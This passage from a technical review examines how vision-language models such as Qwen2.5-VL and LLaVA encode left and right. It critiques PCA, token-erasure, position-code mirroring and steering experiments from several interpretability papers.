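Again, one part stays the same and the other reverses. But here the reversing part, p₁ − p₂, doesn't depend on the objects, so every pair of objects in these two places has the same positional difference at the encoder's input. Later layers can change this difference.

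Li and colleagues used t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together in two dimensions, to plot the learned code vectors of LLaVA-1.5 7B, which has a 24 by 24 grid, and InternVL2.5 8B, which has a 32 by 32 grid. Rows and columns were clearly visible in both plots. The models had learned the layout of the grid, although they received the patches as one long sequence. However, t-SNE doesn't preserve angles or long distances, so the plots can't show whether one direction means "left" across the whole grid.

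Mannes and colleagues studied four stand-alone encoders with learned codes using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. Of 3,840 features, about 20 carried most of the position structure they measured. In one encoder, nearly all of these responded to a band of one or two neighbouring rows or columns. Removing the row features made a patch's row much harder to read but left its column largely readable, and removing the column features did the reverse.

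This separation makes it plausible that the row and column axes are roughly perpendicular. It also suggests that "left" may not be the same step everywhere in the image, since moving between columns 2 and 5 involves different features from moving between columns 9 and 12.

Qwen3-VL combines both kinds of code, and its encoder stretches the learned table to fit the image size, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*.

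### How training can favour one side

A position code makes left and right distinguishable, but a model still has to learn to use the difference for objects it hasn't seen together. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models* (Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa, 2026) studies how a very small model learns this. Like CLIP, the model has an image encoder and a text encoder, which are trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. Each image is a row of ten pixels containing one or two numbered objects, with a caption such as "17 is on the left of 19".

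The researchers reduced the image encoder to a single attention layer with four heads and a learned position code. They trained it on pairs drawn from 15 objects and tested it on pairs drawn from five others, which it had seen only one at a time. It chose the correct caption 82% of the time.

One head usually paid more attention to the object on the right, whichever object that was, while the other heads favoured the left. Suppose a head prefers object X to object Y by an amount T, and prefers the left position to the right by P. Its preference for the object on the left is then

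T + P when X is on the left
−T + P when Y is on the left

The head favours the same side in both cases only if |P| is greater than |T|. In the trained encoder, the position part of the attention score rose or fell steadily from left to right and often outweighed the effect of the objects' identities.

When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the main source of this gradient, accuracy fell from 82% to 55%. Removing all three position-dependent parts they had identified in the attention scores reduced it to 50%, the same as guessing the order. The encoder could still recognise which two objects were present. The gradient is therefore necessary for telling left from right in this small system.

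An attention head that gives more weight to the right mostly passes on the content of the right-hand object, and one that gives more weight to the left mostly passes on that of the left-hand object. The encoder can then represent the objects' order by which head carries each object's content, rather than by a single "left" direction.

A version with RoPE instead of the learned code also generalised to new pairs, and Yamamoto and colleagues found two reasons. First, the encoder adds the same bias vector to every key before rotating it, and rotating this shared part creates a preference for one side that doesn't depend on the object. Second, the keys of different objects pointed in similar directions, so rotation affected them in similar ways.

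Either mechanism could help with the changing signs in Li and colleagues' derivation if the objects' queries were similarly consistent. Yamamoto and colleagues took their queries from one summary token, which is the same for every image, so that part of the problem didn't arise in their encoder.

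## What does PCA of the left, right, front and behind vectors show?

Li and colleagues applied PCA to their direction vectors and got the cross they expected from their derivation, with left opposite right and front opposite behind. The plot is weak evidence on its own, because several other arrangements would look much the same. The researchers also edited the visual tokens and recorded how the model's answers changed. Those experiments suggest that the left–right direction can influence an answer, but that the model usually doesn't need it.

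### The cross

The plot shows all 400 resampled direction vectors, which come from photos of household objects in subset B of What's Up. Li and colleagues say it shows that left and right are collinear and that the left-right and front-behind axes are orthogonal, but they don't report the cosines or how much of the variance each component explains. Without these numbers, we can't tell whether the vectors really form a cross or are four unrelated clusters arranged as a tetrahedron.

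The 400 vectors may come from only four photos. The researchers don't state the number, but they describe sampling repeatedly from the tokens of one A and one B for each relation. With so few photos, the pattern could well be due to chance. Four clusters can be divided into two opposite pairs in three ways, so if four unrelated clusters happened to form a cross, left would still be opposite right one time in three.

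Another problem is that the front–behind axis may represent height in the image and have nothing to do with depth. In the derivation, "behind" means higher up in the image, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't separate "behind" from "above" or "in front of" from "below". They suspect that the model also uses other depth cues, such as the objects' relative sizes, but leave this to future work.

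They also left out diagonal relations such as "top left", which would make a good test. If the cross works as a coordinate system, the vector for "top left" should have a component along each axis. There is no reason to expect this if the cross is only four separate clusters.

### Removing the position code

Li and colleagues repeated the PCA with 2D RoPE removed from the vision encoder, and the vectors no longer formed a cross. This is some evidence against the simplest objection to their plot, that any four groups of resampled tokens would form a cross. The result also fits the derivation, since Qwen2.5-VL's encoder encodes position only through 2D RoPE.

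However, removing RoPE changes much more than the difference between left and right. In the worked example from the derivation, the column part of B's weight was 0.42 with A on the left and 0.75 with A on the right. Without rotation it is 1.08 in both cases, which is larger than either original value.

Changes like this happen for every pair of patches that can attend to each other, in all 32 layers of an encoder trained with the rotations. Patches then probably receive the wrong mixture of information from one another, and a mug's tokens may no longer represent a mug well. The cross could have lost its shape for that reason alone. Li and colleagues don't report whether the model could still name the objects, which would have been a simple check for general damage.

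A more specific test would change the positions and nothing else in the encoder. For example, mirroring the column numbers should swap the left and right clusters and leave the front and behind clusters where they are.

### Mixing in another relation

In the next experiment, Li and colleagues started with photos in which A is to the left of B. They moved every token h of each object towards the average of that object's tokens in another relation, r′:

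h′ = (1 − α) h + α mean(object's tokens in r′)

The mixing strength α is 0 for no change and 1 for full replacement. Because they edited both objects, the direction vector changes in the same way:

v′ = (1 − α) v(left) + α v(r′)

When r′ was "right", performance dropped clearly as α increased. When r′ was "behind", it did not.

This is better evidence than the PCA plot that left and right have a special relationship. Both edits pull all of an object's tokens towards a single average, which blurs the objects in the same way, so blurring can't easily explain why only one edit did harm. An exact tetrahedron can't explain it either, because its corners are all equally far apart and mixing in "right" should have the same effect as mixing in "behind".

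But a cross doesn't predict that "behind" would be harmless. Suppose that the four centred vectors form a perfect cross with arms of length 1, and that the model chooses the relation whose vector has the largest dot product with the centred mixture. The scores are then as follows:

| α | Mixing in "right": score for left | Score for right | Mixing in "behind": score for left | Score for behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
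| 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Mixing in "behind" lowers the score for left more slowly, but it also raises the score for behind. Left therefore loses its lead at α = 0.5 in both cases. (When "right" is mixed in, front and behind stay at 0, so left's lead over its closest rival shrinks at the same rate in both cases too.)

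How surprising the result is depends on how large α was. At α = 1, the direction vector is exactly v(behind), so a model that read its answer from this vector would answer "behind". If performance held up at α = 1, something else must have determined the answer. If α stayed below 0.5, we would expect "behind" to lower performance only a little, but "right" should then have lowered it only slightly more.

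One possible explanation is that the edit leaves a lot of other position information in place. The background tokens don't change, and the language model still gives A's tokens position numbers that belong to the left side of the image. Tokens from a "right" photo contradict this information, but tokens from a "behind" photo contain little information about left and right, so the unedited information could keep the answer at "left". But this doesn't fully explain why the added "behind" signal had so little effect.

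Li and colleagues also describe the effect only as a drop in performance, without saying which answers the model gave instead. A switch from "left" to "right" would show that the edit had reversed the relation, while a mix of other answers would suggest that it had confused the model.

### Erasing the objects

The erasure experiment is more informative, although Li and colleagues designed it to answer a different question, whether one object's tokens contain enough information to determine the relation. They erased an object by replacing all its tokens with the average of the other object's tokens or of the background tokens. They then asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B to choose among "In front of", "Behind", "Left" and "Right", and measured the total probability it gave to the capitalized and lowercase versions of the correct word.

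| Edit | Left | Right | Behind | In front | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.959 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.840 | 0.909 |
| A replaced with background | 0.905 | 0.848 | 0.934 | 0.676 | 0.841 |
| B replaced with background | 0.949 | 0.897 | 0.889 | 0.782 | 0.878 |
| A replaced with B | 0.907 | 0.850 | 0.924 | 0.640 | 0.830 |
| B replaced with A | 0.943 | 0.886 | 0.837 | 0.764 | 0.858 |
| Both replaced with background | 0.897 | 0.850 | 0.884 | 0.583 | 0.804 |

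The last three edits replace B's tokens with copies of A's average, A's tokens with copies of B's average, or both objects' tokens with copies of the background average. Each edit makes the two objects' averages identical, so the direction vector is exactly zero, a consequence the researchers don't discuss. The correct answer still gets a probability of 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.25 for guessing among four options. In these photos, the language model can usually answer correctly without the direction vector that the PCA plot shows.

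This is compatible with the mixing experiment. If several signals all indicate "left", removing one has little effect, but reversing one makes it conflict with the others.

Li and colleagues conclude from the table that a single object's tokens are enough to determine the relation. They cite the fall from 0.909 to 0.858 when A replaces B and mention the opposite replacement alongside it, but the figure for that replacement is 0.830. The bigger problem is that the rest of the image remained in place throughout. To show that A's tokens are enough, the researchers would have to keep those tokens and erase everything else.

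The last row suggests a different conclusion, that much of the information about the relation comes from outside the two objects' tokens. Replacing A with background lowers the correct answer's probability by 0.068, replacing B lowers it by 0.031, and replacing both lowers it by 0.105, which is close to the sum of the two. If the model could get the relation from either object, replacing both should lower the probability by much more than that sum. Instead, most of the probability remains without either object's tokens.

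The tokens next to the objects are one likely source, because the encoder's attention may have given them much information about the objects. Background tokens further away may also carry position signals.

Erasing both objects reduces the probability of the correct answer by 0.257 for "in front of", but by only 0.049 to 0.062 for the other three relations. The model may rely more on the objects' own tokens to recognise "in front of", or it may favour the other answers when it is unsure, which would lower the probability more for "in front of" than for the rest. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, because it gives only the probability of the correct answer.

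Averages may also be a poor substitute for real tokens. Elsewhere in the paper, Li and colleagues shortened the image sequence by replacing each run of neighbouring tokens that decoded to the same word with a single vector. Using a random token from the run worked better than using the run's average, and they suggest that averaging may damage the structure of the tokens. Some of the losses in the erasure table could therefore come from putting unnatural vectors into the language model. Replacing an equal number of random tokens would have given an estimate of this effect, but they didn't run this control.

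### Object tokens against random tokens

In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) used 614 photos from What's Up: 408 from subset B, and 206 from subset A that show an object to the left or right of a table or chair. They drew a mask around each object and replaced every visual token that overlapped it by at least one pixel with a global average over the visual tokens of a large set of ImageNet photos. They repeated the experiment with masks one token narrower and one token wider, and with equal numbers of randomly chosen tokens, averaging the random-token results over three draws.

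For Qwen2.5-VL 7B, accuracy on the four-way relation question changed as follows:

| Tokens replaced | Share of the image | Accuracy | Accuracy with as many random tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 96.11% | – |
| A | 4.23% | 94.79% | 95.38% |
| A and a one-token border | 6.71% | 89.74% | 94.51% |
| B | 6.46% | 95.77% | 95.03% |
| B and a one-token border | 10.16% | 92.83% | 95.12% |

Replacing A's tokens led to eight more errors in 614 photos, while replacing random tokens led to four or five more. Replacing B's tokens did less harm than replacing random ones. These differences are too small to show that the objects' own tokens are especially important for the relation.

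The same edit made Qwen2.5-VL much worse at drawing a box around A. Its success rate, averaged over three levels of strictness, fell from 84.53% to 19.60%. When Liu and colleagues replaced random tokens instead, the rate was 84.35%. So the edit removed information that the model uses to find the object's outline, but the model didn't need that information to say which side the object was on.

Widening the mask around A by one token raised the number of additional errors from 8 to 39, compared with about 10 for random tokens. The added border makes up only 2.5% of the image. The increase supports the idea that neighbouring tokens contain information about the object. But Liu and colleagues didn't replace the border while leaving the object in place, so we don't know whether the border matters when the object's own tokens are present or only when they are missing.

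Liu and colleagues' results agree with the erasure table, but they measured accuracy, while Li and colleagues measured probability, which can fall substantially without changing the answer. That may be why replacing A lowered probability by 0.068 but accuracy by only 1.32 percentage points. Liu and colleagues also replaced one object at a time, so only Li and colleagues' study shows what happens when both are replaced.

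Liu and colleagues also tested two versions of LLaVA-1.5, but the results are less informative. The 7B version scored 24.82% before any edit, which is no better than guessing, so there was no ability for the edit to remove. The 13B version fell from 40.23% to 36.32% after they replaced B and its border. Their paper also includes a PCA comparison like the original one, with and without the position code, and describes the same pattern. It doesn't report cosines or variance shares either, so we still don't know how flat the cross is.

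### Blocking access to the objects' positions

A result from Liu and colleagues seems to contradict all this. They left the visual tokens unchanged but prevented everything after the image, including the question, from attending to the tokens at the objects' positions. When they did this in every layer of the language model, relation accuracy fell sharply, nearly to chance in LLaVA-1.5 13B. In Qwen2.5-VL, blocking these tokens also reduced accuracy more than blocking the same number of random tokens.

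Replacing an object's tokens before the first layer removes the content that the encoder put there. But as the replacement tokens pass through the language model, they can still receive information from other visual tokens, including neighbours that contain traces of the object. The question's tokens can then get this information by attending to the object's position. Blocking attention to that position prevents them from getting either the original content or anything added later from there.

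If this explanation is right, the language model needs access to the places where the objects are, even though it can partly rebuild what belongs there. Liu and colleagues similarly conclude that the model needs a rough connection to the objects but not their exact outlines. Combining the two edits would test the explanation directly. If the replaced tokens collect information from their neighbours, replacing tokens and also preventing them from attending to other visual tokens should reduce accuracy much more than replacing them alone.

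## Does the left-right signal come from the vision encoder's position code?

Most of the experiments so far changed the visual tokens after the vision encoder produced them. When researchers instead mirror the encoder's position code from left to right and leave the image unchanged, most "left" answers become "right" and vice versa, so the code seems to be the main source of the left-right signal. But part of this effect comes from general disruption, and much of the position information ends up outside the objects' own tokens.

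Most of the evidence comes from two 2026 papers. Kelly Cui, Prakash and colleagues published *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision–Language Models* in March, and Enhao Cui and colleagues published *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, the mirroring study, in November.

Earlier work had shown that models need the encoder's position code. In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the row and column numbers in Qwen2.5-VL 7B's encoder, and accuracy on the What's Up benchmark fell from 86.65% to 8.99%. Shuffling the height and width numbers in the language model only lowered it to 80.79%. Shuffling the encoder's code lowered accuracy on questions about objects' attributes by just five points, so the objects probably stayed recognisable. But a shuffle can't show whether the code determines which answer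 the model gives.

### Mirroring the columns

In a grid with W columns, numbered from 0, the mirror edit renumbers column w as W − 1 − w. With 32 columns, a patch in column 3 gets the number 28, but its pixels don't move.

Enhao Cui and colleagues mirror a rotary code by recomputing the rotations in every layer from the mirrored column numbers. This reverses the sign of the column difference between any two patches, and therefore the sign of the sine term in Li and colleagues' derivation. For a learned code, they give each patch the trained vector for the mirrored cell. Qwen3-VL has both kinds of code, so they mirror both.

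We should expect this edit to have some effect. Apart from the position code, an encoder treats a patch nearly the same way wherever it lies, so the edit is close to moving every patch to the other side. However, the content of each patch isn't flipped, and the tokens still enter the language model in their original order with their original position numbers. If the model used any of these to tell left from right, it could keep its original answer.

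The main test uses 383 left–right questions from CV-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions about photos. The first two columns of numbers below show how often the model's answer matches its answer to a truly flipped image. The last two show how many answers changed, counting only questions that the model answered correctly for both the original and the flipped image.

| Model | Match without edit | Match with encoder mirrored | Changed by encoder mirror | Changed by mirroring language model positions |
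|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 6.3% | 89.6% | 93.9% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3 2B | 19.8% | 84.3% | 88.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 46.0% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 0.5% |

The first three are the study's main models. Qwen2.5-VL 3B is harder to interpret because it answers "left" to 71% of the questions, although "left" is correct for only 48%. The mirror changed all of its "right" answers but only 62% of its "left" ones, so part of the effect is the model defaulting to "left". In the other three models, answers changed at similar rates in both directions.

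The column mirror changed only 3–8% of the answers to up–down questions. The opposite experiment also supports the position code as the source of the left-right signal. The researchers flipped the pixels but mirrored the column numbers back, so that the content and the position code indicated opposite left-right orders. On 76–91% of questions, the three headline models then gave a different answer from the one they gave when the image was only flipped.

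### Positions in the language model

Mirroring the visual tokens' position numbers in the language model had almost no effect. The largest effect was 2.8%, for InternVL3 2B in its default mode, which splits the image into several tiles.

Mirroring the column numbers is a weak test for Qwen2.5-VL, because its language model uses them only for very slow rotations. In an image 36 tokens wide, the mirroring changes no angle by more than 0.0062 radians. In InternVL3 the average change is 0.32 radians, so the small effect there is more informative. Enhao Cui and colleagues also mirrored the order in which the tokens enter the language model, without changing their position numbers. This changed at most 3% of left–right answers in any of the four models.

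Without the encoder's column code, the language model may still get some position information from the tokens' order and position numbers. Removing the code lowered accuracy to 48–50%, about the level of guessing, but Qwen2.5-VL 7B and InternVL3 2B each still answered about 45 questions correctly in both orientations. Mirroring the tokens' order and position numbers together changed about 30% of the answers to these questions.

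### The last layer matters most

In Qwen2.5-VL, the researchers could mirror the columns in some encoder layers and leave the others alone. The 7B version gave these results:

| Layers with mirrored columns | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| All 32 | 95.4% |
| The four global-attention layers | 95.4% |
| The last layer, which has global attention | 72.5% |
| The three earlier global-attention layers | 18.7% |
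| The 28 windowed layers | 6.7% |

The small effect of the windowed layers makes sense, since patches in different windows can't exchange information there. The dominance of the last layer is more surprising, but it is possible because a rotary encoder applies the position code again in every layer, so a late layer can override what earlier ones produced. When Mannes and colleagues ran stand-alone rotary encoders with rotations only in the last six layers, 50–71% of the spatial structure had recovered by the last layer. Encoders with learned codes, which add position only once, showed no such recovery when the position features were removed early.

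This makes Li and colleagues' derivation, which has only one attention step, look less unrealistic for Qwen2.5-VL. It doesn't show that the step produces the vectors they derived, because the experiment measures only the model's answers.

### Reversal or disruption?

CV-Bench's left–right questions have only two options, so any edit that makes the model change its answer counts as a successful reversal. A model that guessed at random after the edit would change half its answers. The rates in the first table are well above half, but we can't tell from them how much of the change comes from the mirrored order.

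One comparison shifts the column numbers by half the grid. With 16 columns, column 3 gets the number 11 and column 12 gets 4. This changed 77.6–84.0% of the answers, nearly as many as the mirror. But the shift swaps the two halves of the image, which reverses the left-right order of any two objects on opposite sides, so it isn't a neutral control.

Random reorderings of the columns allow a better comparison. Some happen to reverse the left–right order of the two objects and others happen to keep it. Enhao Cui and colleagues used existing annotations to locate both objects in 57–63% of the questions, then compared the two cases:

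| Model | Changed, order kept | Changed, order reversed | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 31.2% | about 62% | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 16.6% | about 45% | 28.0 |
| InternVL3 2B | 43.5% | about 70% | 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 42.1% | about 61% | 18.9 |

Reversing the objects makes a clear difference in every model. But many answers also change when the order stays the same, a disruption that the two-option test hides. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main results, so it deserves a little less weight than a planned test.

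It also can't separate the objects' order from which half of the image the first-named object is in. This may matter for InternVL3, where the half-grid shift changed 82.6% of answers when it reversed the objects' order and 96.8% when it didn't. Since the shift moves every object to the other half of the image, this pattern is consistent with a model that answers partly from one object's place in the image and gives less weight to the other object. In the other three models, the shift changed more answers when it reversed the order.

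What's Up is a stricter test because its questions have four options, here "left", "right", "on" and "under". The mirror changed at least 99% of the answers that had been correct in both orientations, and 72–95% of these answers moved to the opposite side. A changed answer that landed at random on one of the other three options would be the opposite side only a third of the time. With random reorderings, the Qwen models mostly stayed below that rate. The half-grid shift worked about as well as the mirror, so the effect seems to depend on an orderly rearrangement that swaps the sides, not on mirroring specifically.

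Bounding boxes provide further evidence that mirroring the encoder swaps left and right. The researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL 7B to locate objects from descriptions containing "left" or "right". With the encoder mirrored, the model's box matched the one for the truly flipped image in 57.3% of 131 cases, compared with 3.8% without the edit. General disruption of its output would be unlikely to produce this many matches.

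The mirror does damage other abilities. It lowered counting accuracy by 15.6 points in Qwen2.5-VL 3B and 18.3 points in the 7B version, while flipping the image itself had no effect. With the mirror, neither version could read any printed word correctly, although about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse.

A model can also answer incorrectly even when its position code works. Swapping the two objects in a question reverses the correct relation, but for 64–93% of the errors that the Qwen2.5-VL models and InternVL3 2B made on unedited images, the model gave the same relation after the swap. It may have failed to connect the relation to the right object, to find the objects, or to take the second object into account. Changing the position code wouldn't necessarily fix any of these problems.

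### Position information in the background

The mirroring results show where the signal starts. Kelly Cui and colleagues studied which visual tokens carry it to the language model, using simple images of three coloured squares in a row or column. The model had to name, for example, the colour of the square to the left of the green one. Their main model was Qwen2-VL 7B, which has a rotary encoder.

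They first trained a probe on the squares' tokens after the connector to tell left, middle and right apart. It was nearly perfect on new images. They then applied it to the blank background, where it gave the tokens above and below each square that square's label, so the predictions formed vertical strips.

In Gemma 3 4B, whose encoder has a learned position code, the strips are present from the start because tokens in the same column receive similar position vectors. In Qwen2-VL, they form over the first five to ten encoder layers as attention spreads position information along rows and columns.

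The strips could appear even if background tokens contain no information about the squares, because a token in column 3 could simply encode "column 3", which would be enough for the probe. To separate place from order, the researchers shifted the row of squares so that the rightmost square in one layout sat where the leftmost square sat in the other. A probe trained on both layouts learned to tell these two squares apart, so their tokens encode each square's order in the row. But a probe trained on one layout often failed on the other, with accuracy of at most 10% in Gemma and 60% in Qwen2-VL, so the tokens also encode each square's place in the image.

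The next experiment tested whether the model uses the position information in the strips. The researchers took a second image with the outer colours reversed, then copied its right strip over the first image's left strip and its left strip over the first image's right. Each place kept its colour but received position information from the opposite side. Qwen2-VL then named the square on the wrong side. Copying only the squares' own tokens didn't reliably change the answer.

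So the background tokens matter, at least in combination with the squares. But a strip contains many more tokens than a square, so some of the difference may come from the size of the edit.

The result held in four of the five models. In one of these, Qwen3-VL 8B, the swap had no effect on the tokens after the connector but worked from the first layers of the language model onwards, probably because this model also receives encoder features at those layers. The exception was Pixtral 12B, where swapping strips worked only in layers 8–17 of the language model, which suggests that the order is built there. Pixtral was also much less accurate on these images, at 55–63%.

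### A backup in the language model

To see what the language model can do by itself, Kelly Cui and colleagues removed the encoder's order information. They replaced each square's tokens with tokens from an image containing only a square of the same colour, in the middle, and took the background tokens from an empty image. Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy fell from 100% to 60%, with chance at 33%. With pictures of real objects, it fell to 43%.

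In this condition, swapping the squares' tokens alone did change the answer, but only in layers 11–20 of the language model. The language model had apparently computed the order itself and stored it at the objects' positions. The researchers conclude that models have two mechanisms for spatial binding, the linking of objects to their places relative to one another. The main one comes from the encoder and spreads across the image, while the secondary one forms in the language model and stays at the objects' positions. This agrees with the weak effect that the mirroring study found after removing the encoder's column code.

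The balance may differ for other tasks. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models* (Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig, 2026) studied how LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL-3.5 draw boxes around objects. Probes for a patch's exact row and column worked in the encoders' early layers, largely failed by the encoders' final layers, and worked again inside the language model. Shuffling all the visual tokens before they entered the language model reduced InternVL-3.5's success rate from 72.64% to 4.70%.

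They conclude that the language model reconstructs position instead of taking it from the encoder. That may well be true for exact boxes in these models. But a left–right question needs only a coarse position, which could survive when the exact row and column are no longer readable. A random shuffle also scatters an object's tokens across the sequence, so it does more damage than mirroring does.

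Position information has to reach the end of the prompt before it affects an answer. According to *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026), it can get there directly from the visual tokens or through the words of the question, and models can fall back on the second route when the first is blocked. Kang and colleagues find much of the position information in the words that name the objects.

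### Strengthening the signal in photographs

If the encoder's signal is the main one, strengthening it should correct some errors. Kelly Cui and colleagues tested this on 440 pairs of objects in photos from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. They trained probes to tell left from right and above from below, then added the probe directions to every visual token:

new token = token + α × probe direction

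The strength α ranged from 1 to 15. The model answered each question twice, once with each order of the two answer options, and scored only if it was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25%.

| Test | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen2-VL 2B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 52.7% | 60.0% |
| Best strength for each pair, retesting only failures | 72% | 82% |
| Strength of 6 for all, retesting every pair | 53.6% | 70.9% |

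In the paper's main result (middle row), the edit corrected 40% of Gemma's failures and 55% of Qwen2-VL's, compared with 10% and 13% for random directions. These figures are upper limits because they use the best strength for each pair, which can't be chosen without knowing the correct answer. They also assume that the edit never makes a correct answer wrong. With the same strength for every pair, Qwen2-VL still improved by 11 points, but Gemma gained almost nothing because the edit made 18.5% of its correct answers wrong.

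It is also unclear what the edit strengthens. The formula adds the same vector to every token, which leaves the differences between tokens unchanged:

(a + c) − (b + c) = a − b

The edit therefore can't directly widen the gap between tokens on the left and right, so any improvement must come from how the language model's layers respond to the shift. In Qwen2-VL 2B, editing with a left–right probe also corrected 33% of the above–below failures, almost as many as the 35% corrected with the above–below probe. The researchers see this as evidence of a shared code for order, but the shift may instead help with spatial questions in some more general way. The strip swaps are better evidence that the model uses the encoder's signal.

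### What this means for averaging object tokens

Averaging only an object's tokens is a reasonable way to look for a left–right direction, since probes trained on those tokens recover position nearly perfectly. But the resulting vector captures only part of the position information the model can use. This helps explain why the correct answer kept most of its probability when Li and colleagues erased both objects. Changing only the objects' tokens can make the signal seem less important than it is, so experiments should also test changes to whole strips.

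The strips are another reason to suspect that a vector for "left of B" partly encodes "on the left of the image". Researchers could estimate that part by averaging background tokens well above or below each object, in the same columns, and subtracting those averages in the same way. If this background vector points in the same direction as the object vector, position in the image may explain most of the result. Researchers could also use photos with both objects in the same half of the image, where a direction that encodes "left of B" should still separate A from B.

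## How does an object's position reach the words that name it?

When a model answers "Is the dog to the left or right of the cat?", the objects' positions start out in the visual tokens. In the middle layers of the language model, the words "dog" and "cat" take on information about where each object is, and changing that information often changes the answer. The evidence that positions reach these words is good, but it is less clear how much the model normally relies on this information, partly because some of the experiments used very large edits.

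### Swapping hidden states between mirrored photos

Kang and colleagues took photos from COCO-Spatial, a set of everyday scenes with labelled spatial relations, and mirrored each one. They ran the model on both versions with the same question. At one layer, they replaced some of the hidden states in the original run with those from the mirrored run, then let the remaining layers continue as usual. They measured the effect as

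shift = (P(original) − P(swapped)) / (P(original) − P(mirrored))

where P is the log probability of the answer that is correct for the original photo. A shift of 0 means that the swap had no effect, and 1 means that the model answered as if it had seen the mirrored photo.

| Hidden states replaced | Layers where the answer changes |
|---|---|
| All visual tokens | Early layers, with less effect further on |
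| The words that name the objects | A narrow band of middle layers |
| All text tokens | From the middle layers onwards |

This pattern suggests that position information moves from the visual tokens to the object words and then to later text. Replacing the object words does nothing if it happens too early, because they haven't received the information yet, or too late, because other tokens already have it. When Kang and colleagues replaced the same number of randomly chosen other words, the effect was much smaller.

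Their other control is less useful. They recoloured the photo instead of mirroring it, and the shifts varied erratically between about −20 and 20. Recolouring a photo hardly changes the answer to a left–right question, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. If P(original) and P(recoloured) differ by 0.01, a random change of 0.2 gives a shift of 20. The noise comes mostly from the formula, so we can learn little about the model from it.

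Colour words can apparently carry position too. In 100 pairs of images, the two objects stayed in place but swapped colours, and the question was about an object's colour. Replacing the colour words' hidden states in the middle layers changed the answer. In Kang and colleagues' example, replacing those of the object's name had no effect. They conclude that each colour word stores the place where its colour appears, and that the model matches this place to the object's. The experiment doesn't rule out that the colour word instead stores which object has that colour, without any position.

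### Is the grid real?

Kang and colleagues extracted spatial IDs, the part of an object word's hidden state that encodes the object's position, from 11 models. When plotted along their horizontal and vertical axes, the IDs from the middle layers formed an approximate 4 by 4 grid. The hidden states of the words "left" and "right" also fell closer to the leftmost and rightmost IDs, respectively.

The grid is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method would produce one from almost anything. Suppose the 16 IDs were unrelated vectors of equal length, all at right angles to one another before centring. Their projections onto the horizontal axis would be proportional to −3, −1, 1 and 3, because that axis weights the columns by those numbers. The same would happen with the rows, so the plot would show a perfect grid.

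The two cases differ in how much of the variance lies along the two axes. For 16 unrelated vectors, the share is 2/15, or 13%, whereas Kang and colleagues found half or more in their checks. The real IDs therefore lie much closer to a plane than unrelated vectors would, although up to half of their variation is outside it.

The IDs were also fairly stable. They changed little when the question was only whether the objects were in the image, so the model seems to attach positions to object words even when the question isn't about position. Changing the objects' size reduced the variance along the axes by 10–20%, but it stayed at about half or more.

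In some models, the horizontal and vertical axes were highly correlated, which suggests that these models partly mix up the two dimensions. Kang and colleagues tested this directly in LLaVA and found that moving an object word along one axis didn't affect answers about the other.

### From the position code to the word

Kang and colleagues offer a simple account of how the IDs could arise. It has three steps:

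1. The visual token at place p is the sum of its content and its position: x(p) = s + P ψ(p). Here ψ(p) is the position code and P is a matrix that translates it into the model's space.
2. In one attention head, the object's name puts all its attention on the token that shows the object. The head multiplies this token by two fixed matrices, W_V and W_out, and adds the result to the word's hidden state.
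3. Subtracting the word's average over all 16 places removes the meaning of the word and the content s, because neither depends on the place.

This leaves the spatial ID

Δ(p) ≈ M (ψ(p) − average ψ), with M = W_out W_V P

M doesn't depend on the object, so any object at a given position gets the same ID. The model can then compare "left" with "right" by taking the dot product of Δ(p) with a fixed vector.

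The weak point of this account is step 1, which assumes that content and position add. This assumption gives different objects a shared "left" direction, which Li and colleagues' derivation for rotary codes couldn't show. Kang and colleagues consider the assumption safe because models include an explicit position code. The assumption holds at the input of an encoder with a learned code, but a rotary code only rotates queries and keys, so the encoder's attention first has to convert those rotations into something that the tokens contain.

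Kang and colleagues found similar IDs for time in LLaVA-Video and VideoLLaMA3, which receive the video's length and number of frames as text. They take this as a sign that a model can develop such IDs without an explicit position code.

A test of the link between position codes and spatial IDs used a linear map to predict the IDs from only the codes' two or three strongest dimensions.

| Model | R² with two dimensions | R² with three dimensions |
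|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.61 | 0.90 |

R² is the share of the variance that the map explains. Three random dimensions would explain about a fifth of the variance across 16 places, so these fits are far better than chance. But Kang and colleagues measured R² on the same data they used to fit the map. More importantly, any two sets of vectors that change smoothly across rows and columns will fit each other well. The result shows that the IDs and the codes have a similar layout. One may cause the other, but the result doesn't demonstrate it.

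Kang and colleagues suggest that the three dimensions are horizontal, vertical and radial, but there may be a simpler explanation. Their formulas don't centre the position codes, so the strongest dimension could be what all the codes have in common. This shared part would explain nothing about position, and the next two dimensions would be the two axes of the grid. We would then expect about half of the full fit with two dimensions and most of it with three, which roughly matches the table.

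### Steering with spatial IDs

If the model uses the spatial IDs, changing them should change its answers. For COCO-Spatial questions, Kang and colleagues added the ID of one place to an object word and subtracted the ID of the mirrored place, choosing the places most likely to reverse the answer. This reversed a median of about 64% of answers across the 11 models, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length as the IDs.

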